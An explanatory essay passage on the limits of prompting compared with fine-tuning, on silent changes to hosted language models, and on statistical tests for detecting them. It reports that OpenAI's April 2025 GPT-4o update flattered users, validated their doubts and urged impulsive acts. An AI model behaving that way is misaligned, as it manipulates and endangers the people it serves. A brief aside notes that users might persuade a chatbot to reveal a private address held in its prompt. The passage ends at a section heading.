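When no prompt produced the behaviour they wanted, customers could once fine-tune the model instead, but providers are now closing those services. How much customers lose depends partly on whether a suitable prompt exists, which is a mathematical question. It also depends on how well real models learn from a prompt compared with training, which has to be tested by experiment.

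### A transformer that runs any program

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which predict each token using weighted averages of information from the tokens before it, a step called attention. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, which means there is a transformer with fixed weights that can compute anything a computer program can, if it gets the right prompt.

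The prompt is a program for a very simple machine. The machine has two tapes, which are endless rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and a pointer on each tape. An instruction can move a pointer one cell, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit, or halt. For example, this program flips the digit in the current cell:

1. If the cell holds 1, go to line 4.
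2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The transformer runs the program by writing out each step. If the cell holds 0, it writes that the condition in line 1 failed, then "write 1", then "halt". It has no separate memory for the tapes, so it computes what a cell holds from the steps it has already written. Qiu and colleagues needed only 23 different tokens for all programs and all steps.

The written steps are essential, because without them a transformer can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd in strings of arbitrary length. The proof also assumes that attention can put all its weight on the best-matching token, but real models always spread some of it over the others. Most importantly, Qiu and colleagues chose the weights so that the network would run programs. GPT-4o got its weights from training, mostly on text, and the proof doesn't show that any prompt would make it run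 programs too.

### Limits for a model with fixed weights

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) studied soft prompts, vectors placed before the input that need not correspond to words. They proved that, under mild conditions, for every single-layer transformer there is a pair of examples that no soft prompt of any length can teach it. The same limit applies to text prompts, because a soft prompt can do anything a text prompt can.

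Both inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, end in the same token $x_0$ but need different outputs there. With a prompt $P$ in front, attention at that token gives

$$\text{Att}(x_0, [P, X_i]) = \lambda_i\,\text{Att}(x_0, X_i) + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\text{Att}(x_0, P)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the input. The prompt contributes the vector $\text{Att}(x_0, P)$, which points the same way for both inputs. A longer prompt can change this vector but can't supply a different one for each input. Wang and colleagues chose the examples so that no single vector works for both.

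In the paper's experiment on a single layer, making the prompt longer stopped reducing the error after a certain point. Retraining part of the layer's weights, even with a small LoRA update, brought the error close to zero. Real models have dozens of layers, and the paper proves limits on prompting them only under restrictive conditions on the weights and the prompt.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) proves a limit on ordinary text prompts that holds for transformers with any number of layers. For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompts must have polynomial length. This means that if the longest answer has $L$ tokens, the prompt may have up to $cL^d$ tokens, where $c$ and $d$ are constants.

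The proof uses two different questions of the same length, $x$ and $z$:

1. Put the same prompt before both questions and the same text after them. As the prompt and the text grow, the model's outputs for the two questions converge. This is because attention is a weighted average, and in any given transformer the largest weight can exceed the smallest only by some fixed factor. If that factor is 100, the ten tokens of a question get at most about 0.1 per cent of the attention among a million others.
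2. Ask for two answers that share a long opening and differ only in the last token, which should be A for $x$ and B for $z$.
3. There are only finitely many short prompts, and each works for only finitely many pairs of answers. Some openings are therefore out of reach of every short prompt, so only a long prompt could work.
4. With a long prompt and a long opening, the outputs for the two questions are almost the same. The model can't make A very likely after $x$ and also make B very likely after $z$.

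Once the outputs are close enough, the two probabilities add up to at most 1.1, so

$$\sqrt{P(\text{A} \mid x)\,P(\text{B} \mid z)} \leq \frac{1.1}{2} = 0.55.$$

On the token that distinguishes the answers, the model does little better than a coin toss.

### What the theorems mean for a one-line correction

The 2026 theorem seems to contradict the 2024 one, since it covers every transformer with ordinary attention, including any built for the purpose. The main difference is that Qiu and colleagues' transformer can put all its attention weight on one token however long the text is, so the question keeps its influence as the text grows. Their transformer can also write out as many intermediate steps as it needs, whereas Yu and colleagues require the exact answer immediately.

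Yu and colleagues' result also depends on answers of unlimited length. They prove that if the answers have a maximum length, a transformer built for the questions can produce any set of answers with the right prompt.

A 30-token line about Mark Rutte can still change a two-word answer. Trained models can give one token vastly more attention than another, so the convergence in step 1 may matter only for texts far longer than anyone uses.

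Another of Yu and colleagues' theorems shows how far such guarantees can be from practice. It limits how much a prompt's pass rate on $N$ test cases can differ from its pass rate on new ones. For all prompts of up to $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $T$, the difference is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L \ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5 \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For 100-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000, keeping the difference below 10 points with 95 per cent confidence would take about 945,000 test cases. The number is so large because the guarantee has to cover every possible prompt at once. A researcher who has already chosen a prompt can get the same guarantee for it from fewer than 200 held-out cases.

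Yu and colleagues also prove that a short prompt's average effect per token fades as the answer grows, a result that may be more relevant in practice. They tested different prompts on 90 competition mathematics problems. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 59 without a prompt and 59 when told to give a strict step-by-step proof. It solved 84 when given a short outline of each solution. This is weak support for the theory, because the outlines came from the answers and gave part of them away. When the prompt contained the outlines for all 90 problems, the model solved 77, and some of its failures came from following an outline for a different problem.

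### Learning the same facts from a prompt and from training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model made-up facts, either by fine-tuning or in the prompt, then checked which of several answers it assigned the highest probability.

One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training text gave each name before its description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model almost always answered correctly when the facts were in its prompt, but almost never did after fine-tuning, because it chose other names that had appeared as answers in its training examples. A model fine-tuned only on "The secretary general of NATO is Mark Rutte" could similarly fail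 when asked which alliance Rutte leads.

Prompting also worked much better than fine-tuning for deductions, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Its advantage was smaller on a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with invented names. There, the fine-tuned model answered some reversed questions correctly, probably because related facts suggested the same answer. Neither method worked well for categories about which the model had seen only one fact.

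Better training data removed most of fine-tuning's disadvantage compared with prompting. Lampinen and colleagues put the training facts in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. When fine-tuning is possible, it therefore makes sense to train the model on a fact's consequences as well as the fact.

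The difference is also large after a single training update. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about short passages. It answered 87.7 per cent correctly with the passage in its prompt, and 47.3 per cent after one training step on the passage. First training a LoRA module to learn well from single steps raised the second figure to 72.0 per cent. So part of the gap comes from how the developer prepared the model, and customers of a closed model can't change that.

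Training does better than prompting when the task is to learn a regular pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact grammar rules. They scored each model on whether it gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with one error, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

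Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the better models scored 0.75 or more and the weakest scored below 0.6. Fine-tuning still did better in most models when both methods had the same number of examples. In-context learning also did worse when the strings used tokens that are rare in training data. When Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar rules for the test, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

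The results differ partly because the tests differ. Lampinen and colleagues asked for conclusions that looked unlike the training examples, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' main test used new strings of the same kind. Prompting can also teach a skill better than fine-tuning. It did when Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented procedure similar to differentiation, especially with few examples. Ghosh and colleagues' models had at most 13 billion parameters and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so today's closed models may learn such string patterns much better from a prompt.

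### What commercial fine-tuning taught

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold in 2024. They trained five models, with up to 30 passes through the data, on questions and answers about news from September 2024, fictional people, revised medical guidelines and renamed functions in a programming library. They then asked the models the same questions and new ones that required the same facts. These are the results for three of the models.

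| Test | GPT-4o mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, same question | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 56 | 0 |
| Fictional people, same question | 100 | 91 | 4 |
| Fictional people, reworded | 89 | 19 | 2 |
| Medical guidelines, same question | 96 | 72 | 16 |
| Medical guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 30 | 16 |
| Renamed functions, same question | 100 | 94 | 0 |
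| Renamed functions, used in code | 18 | 6 | 2 |

Across all five models, accuracy on the new questions averaged 37 per cent for new facts and 19 per cent for updated ones. The three OpenAI models averaged about 60 and 25 per cent, but the two Gemini models barely learned the training questions and lowered the overall averages.

Fine-tuning also caused errors outside the edit scope. One training question asked for the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024, and the answer was 103 degrees. When Wu and colleagues changed the year to 2030, a tuned model still answered 103 degrees, although it should have said it couldn't know. No model responded correctly to more than 10 per cent of these altered questions.

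Wu and colleagues report no test with the facts in the prompt, so their figures don't show how much better a prompt would have done. They also used the default settings and mostly trained on one wording of each question. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that more varied examples would have helped.

### Choosing between a prompt and fine-tuning

For a few corrections, prompting is usually cheaper than tuning. Google charges one and a half times the base price for tuned models, so for a 1,000-token request, putting the corrections in the prompt costs less if they add fewer than 500 tokens, or about 16 corrections of 30 tokens each. Including the price of training and the higher price of the tuned model's output would favour prompting further.

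| | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | One request, so the program must send the correction again each time | Until the provider retires the model |
| Cost per call | Extra input tokens, which some providers discount if they repeat | No extra tokens, but training costs money and the price per token may be higher |
| Number of examples | One sentence can be enough for a fact | OpenAI requires at least 10, and regular patterns may need hundreds |
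| New skills | Works best for skills close to what the model can already do | Better for regular patterns with many examples |
| Removal of knowledge | None | Unreliable, since old answers can return |
| Side effects | Can change answers to related questions, but only in requests that include the correction | Can affect every request to the tuned model |

The two methods also work together. A company can fine-tune a model to produce a certain format and put current facts in the prompt, where they are easier to replace.

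### Suppressing a fact without removing it

A correction in the prompt leaves the old fact in the weights, so GPT-4o can name Jens Stoltenberg again if the program omits the line about Rutte or a higher-ranking instruction overrides it. This error does little harm when the old fact is merely outdated.

The difference between prompting and changing the weights matters more when the aim is to stop a model from revealing something, such as a private person's address. A company can use a system prompt to tell its chatbot never to give the address, but anyone who uses the same model without that prompt may still get it. If the prompt contains the address, a user might also persuade the chatbot to repeat it.

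Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it can also leave the old fact in use. The model may give the new fact when asked directly and still rely on the old one elsewhere. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on guidelines including one that raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for adults without other conditions. When they asked for the age directly, the model answered 75. When they described a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine and gave the age as 60.

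Editing the weights may come closer than prompting to removing a fact. In Zheng and colleagues' test of successive edits, ROME reduced the probability of the oldest answer to almost nothing. But that doesn't prove the information is gone, since another wording or further training might bring it back. Researchers who have the weights can also look for traces inside the network. Customers of a closed model can only ask it questions, which may show that a fact remains but can't prove that it has been removed.

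## How hosted models change under the same name

Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that tested its correction about Mark Rutte on Gemini 3.7 Flash that September would therefore have tested a model its customers no longer use. Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Google disclosed the redirect in its changelog, but that nothing in the model's answers reveals it.

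### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that should keep serving the same version. An alias is a general name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, that the provider can point to a different version. In November 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a snapshot from June, and OpenAI planned to move it to a newer one on 11 December, according to documentation quoted in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a post on OpenAI's forum. Programs that used the alias would then get a different model without any change to their code.

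Some aliases switch to new model versions often. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update to it on 24 November and recommends other models for finished products. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or to a model that can change. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date, but Anthropic treats it as a snapshot. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash looks equally specific, yet on 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced the model under that name with a retrained version of the same architecture and size. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) also shows that the older name deepseek-chat pointed to eleven successive versions between May 2024 and April 2026, two of them released seven days apart.

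Such updates can be large. When DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-flash on 17 October, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. An experiment that used deepseek-flash from September to November would have mixed results from two quite different models.

### What can change behind a name

Even a snapshot usually fixes only the weights. Anthropic warns developers that the software around a model can change and slightly alter its behaviour, and names the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as examples. The text that a customer receives can be written as

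$$y = g\big(f_\theta(h, c, x;\, s)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question and $c$ the customer's correction, as before. The provider may add hidden instructions $h$, sets the defaults for settings $s$ such as the amount of reasoning, and can pass the result through a filter $g$. It also chooses the hardware and software that compute $f_\theta$. Any of these could affect an answer about NATO.

| What changes | Possible effect |
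|---|---|
| Weights | The model follows the correction more or less readily |
| Numerical precision | Rounding reverses the order of two names that were almost tied |
| Serving software | A fault sends the request to a wrongly configured server |
| Hidden instructions | A new rule about brevity removes the date on which Rutte took office |
| Safety filters | The service blocks a question about NATO's weapons that it used to answer |
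| Default settings | With less reasoning, the model fails to get from Rutte to the capital of the Netherlands |
| Routing | A different model answers |

Facchini divides these changes into two groups. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, for example with a new filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model itself. An outsider can't tell which kind has occurred from the model's answers alone. Facchini classified 43 passages from six companies' documents and counted a change as version drift only if the company stated that the model was the same.

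### Changes that providers have confirmed

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, OpenAI had served the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

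OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, these changes probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before launch tracked flattery. OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

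Anthropic's models got worse in August and September 2025 because of three faults in the systems that run them. The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

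*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, adds that 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong server when the fault began on 5 August. The share grew after 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it spread requests across servers. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's Bedrock the share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18 per cent, so researchers who bought the same model from different sellers could have got different results.

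The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters showed up in some English answers. In the third, some steps in choosing the next token used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Engineers had unknowingly been hiding a related fault with a workaround since December 2024. They removed the workaround on 26 August, believing that they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

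Anthropic described two of the faults publicly on 9 September, five weeks after the first began. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), it said the first fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It published the figure of 16 per cent in its full account on 17 September.

In 2026, Claude Code's answers got worse again, this time because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three such changes.

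| Change in Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| A hidden instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic had told users inside the program about the first change. The hidden instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. None of the three changes affected customers who used the API directly.

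Safety filters can also change while the weights stay the same. Facchini reports that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, when Anthropic brought it back with a new filter and the same weights. In Claude Code, if the filters flag a request to a Fable model, the program automatically switches to another model. The flagged requests are most often about cybersecurity or biology. A researcher testing Fable on these topics through Claude Code could therefore mistake another model's answers for Fable's and include them in its score.

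On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that from 14 September it would send all V4 Pro requests to the newer V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro was ready. But DeepSeek now says in its changelog that V4 Pro remains available after that date because users asked for it. DeepSeek did retire V4 Flash, and it temporarily sends requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash.

### What user complaints can show

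In both Anthropic cases, users noticed a problem before the company's own tests detected it, but their complaints didn't reveal the cause. In 2025, the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. In March 2026, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems.

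Complaints can also lead researchers to blame the wrong thing. Someone whose API experiment went badly in April 2026 might have cited the many reports that Claude had got worse, although the changes behind those reports never reached the API. Researchers can more safely treat complaints as a reason to rerun a test. A change is established when the provider confirms it, or when the same prompts give results that differ by more than ordinary variation.

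Outsiders can't inspect a provider's servers, so they can't tell from complaints or denials whether the provider deliberately weakens a model when those servers are busy. Anthropic states that it never does this, and the faults it found explain the 2025 reports without any such policy.

### Did GPT-4 forget what a prime number is?

The best-known evidence of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in how the versions did mathematics, wrote code and answered sensitive questions. The most quoted result was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent.

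All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100 per cent and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, though neither can tell the two apart. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also tested composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They interpreted this as a change in the model's usual guess rather than the loss of an ability.

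Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The June figure is about what guessing would give. The March version must have done more than guess, because always answering "prime" would score only 50 per cent when half the numbers are composite. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version being less willing to reason step by step when told to. The reply was therefore right about the headline figure, but the revised test still shows a real loss of accuracy with that prompt.

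The code test had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as executable only if the whole text ran without editing, and they did not check whether the code did what the question asked. GPT-4's share of executable answers fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, meaning what it does with a particular one. Further training can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability mostly intact. They agreed that such changes still cause problems for people who build on the model. If a program sends GPT-4's answer straight to a code interpreter, formatting marks around the code will break the program even if the code itself has improved. Similarly, a new version may be able to use a correction,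 such as the line about Rutte, but need it in a different place or with different demonstrations.

### How long providers keep a model

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Facchini compared the promises of five providers and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, as they stood on 29 October 2026.

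| Company | Minimum notice it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, three months or about two weeks, depending on the type of model | GPT-4.1: three months |
| Google | None for stable models, two weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: three and a half months |
| Mistral | Six months for generally available models, one month for others | Mistral Large 2411: three months |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: published only the removal date |
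| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before 1 September 2027 |

OpenAI and Mistral have each given half the notice they promised before shutting down some models. OpenAI announced the January shutdown of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 October 2026, and Facchini found no stated reason for the short notice. OpenAI did give the promised notice for GPT-5 and o3, which got exactly six months, from 11 June to 11 December.

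Customers have little recourse when a provider breaks such a promise, because none of the contracts that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model or a notice period. The promises are in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. Google's terms allow it to discontinue an API whenever it likes, and OpenAI's let customers leave if an update substantially reduces what the service can do.

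Promises about snapshots, the fixed versions that four of the six companies offer, are limited too. Anthropic makes the firmest commitment, but that commitment excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI tells developers that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Mistral warns that changes can affect users of its aliases without notice.

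A model may still exist after it is retired. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't give customers access to them. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It also lets programs look up that date through the API, so customers don't have to rely on someone reading the announcements.

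### When an audit expires

An audit tests the model offered under a given name on one date, but people may rely on the result for much longer. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and each result is valid for up to a year. Facchini argues that a provider can make such a result obsolete at any time, and that neither the audit nor the model's answers would show that this had happened.

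Facchini had models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied. A year after the September 2025 audit, two of its four models had been retired and Together AI had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only the dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name. It received the same 5,400 prompts in both years.

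GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities more money than other founders, by 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 and 0.37 in 2026. The premium for French names over white American names fell from 0.30 to zero. In a joint test of nine such effects, the pattern had changed (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant once Facchini corrected for nine comparisons and allowed for the small number of names.

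This is moderate evidence that something about the snapshot changed. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second audit, the university effect was 0.38, almost the same as before, which suggests that the model varies little between runs. Other models were less steady. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a year. In 2025, Facchini's program also didn't record which model the server reported using, and the results can't show whether OpenAI changed the weights or only the way it served them.

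There is stronger evidence that an audit of one model doesn't carry over to its successor. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor, V4 Pro, funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

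Elite founders received more money in all sixteen runs, across five providers and thirteen months, so the old audits' finding of a preference held up even though the size of the preference changed. The same may be true of tests of corrections. A bare statement can probably spoil answers to neighbouring questions in the next model too, but a specificity score of 85 per cent applies only to the version tested.

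Facchini recommends auditing several models, labeling every response with the version that produced it, and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces a change. The last two measures would have revealed Google's redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash. They are less useful against version drift, because providers rarely say when it happens. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the server returned the same model name throughout and Anthropic announced no change that could have prompted a new audit.

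## Detecting an unannounced model change

Suppose a researcher tests the line about Mark Rutte on a closed model in November and wants to rely on it in December. The model's name is the same, and the provider has announced no change. The researcher can send November's prompts again and compare the answers, but sampling and rounding will make some answers differ even if the model hasn't changed. It is therefore more useful to compare how often the model gave each answer in November with how often it gives that answer in December.

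### Comparing two dates

A two-sample test can compare the service's answers from November with its answers from December. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the service gives the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in November, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability in December. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$ for every prompt. The p-value is the chance that two samples from an unchanged service would differ at least as much as these two do.

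With an open model, a tester can download the weights and draw new samples from $P$ at any time. With a closed model, the only samples from $P$ are the answers somebody stored in November. The researcher therefore has to start sampling before there is any reason to suspect a change, ideally on the day they first test the correction.

### How many answers to collect

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question, and the share of "yes" answers falls from 62 to 55 per cent. To detect this, the researcher needs about

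$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.62 \times 0.38 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{(0.62 - 0.55)^2} \approx 773$$

answers on each date. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change, called the power, at 80 per cent. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many answers.

With a larger reference sample, each later check needs fewer new answers. If 5,000 answers are stored from November, the December check needs only about 430. It makes sense to collect a large reference sample at the start, because nobody can add to it after the model changes.

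Using one prompt is risky because a change may not affect it. Suppose an update moves the answers to one prompt in five by 30 percentage points and doesn't affect the rest. A researcher using a single prompt has an 80 per cent chance of having picked an unaffected one. With ten prompts, the chance that at least one is affected is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. Detecting a fall from 62 to 32 per cent takes about 67 answers per prompt on each date, even with the stricter threshold that ten tests require (0.05 divided by 10). Ten prompts therefore need 670 answers on each date, fewer than the single prompt in the first example.

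Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, so the frequencies of their choices help to identify them. The researchers store 1,000 answers per prompt as a reference and collect 50 per prompt for each check. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of frequencies for each prompt and gives a p-value $p_j$. They combine the five like this:

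$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j)\big], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, $T$ is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. The four uninformative prompts make the p-value five times larger, but the result is still significant at the 0.01 level.

Miao and colleagues tried their test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, by substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time with 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. They designed it to catch resellers who substitute one model for another, and a small update to the same model would be harder to detect. But the test needs only text, so a researcher can also use it to compare a provider's current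 answers with its past ones.

### Checking every week

A researcher who checks every week at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three false alarms a year. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93 per cent. Dividing the threshold by 52 reduces the yearly risk to 5 per cent, but the yes-or-no example then needs about 1,690 answers on each date instead of 773.

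Checks that share a reference sample are not independent. If the answers in that sample happened to be unusual, every later check will tend to show a difference, even if the model has not changed. A second reference sample, taken a few days after the first, helps reveal this.

Another solution is to accumulate evidence over time, as *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) does for streams of text. A program uses past observations to bet imaginary money on how the data may have shifted. In the simplest version of such a test, the odds are fair as long as nothing has changed, so the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20, however often the researcher checks the results.

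### Comparing whole answers

Yes-or-no questions and short lists cover little of what people use language models for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer texts. They measure the similarity $k(y, y')$ of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. The distance between two dates is then

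$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y_1')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_2, y_2')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y_2)]$$

where $y_1$ and $y_1'$ are answers from the first date, and $y_2$ and $y_2'$ are answers from the second. Suppose two answers from the same month agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from November and one from December agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

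To judge whether a distance of 6 is large, a program shuffles the answers between the two months many times and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of at least 6.

Gao and colleagues tried this test on open models that they had altered themselves. They quantised some models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and added a hidden statistical watermark to the text of others. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

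They then compared 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, sold by nine companies in the summer of 2024, with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The survey used Meta's public weights as the reference, but the test works just as well with stored answers from a closed model.

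### Tracking log-probabilities

An answer shows only which token the server picked, whereas log-probabilities also show how close the alternatives were. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These vary a little from request to request, so the researchers repeat the request and average the values for each token. If $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ on the two dates, and $m$ is the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

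$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\big|$$

If "Hello" changes from −0.9 to −0.8 and "Hi" from −1.2 to −1.5, and no other tokens appear, $S$ is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2. Shuffling the requests between the dates gives the p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and measured how well three methods distinguished them from the originals. The score is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

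| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for all three methods to detect because it changes the weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They raised an alarm only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed small changes. None of the 19 models on OpenAI's own API, including the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o, triggered an alarm, but GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure triggered one. They asked four companies about earlier alarms, but two didn't reply and two declined to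 give details, so the number of real changes is unknown.

The method depends on log-probabilities, which few of the newest closed models offer. In 2025, only 23 per cent of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them.

### Using near ties instead

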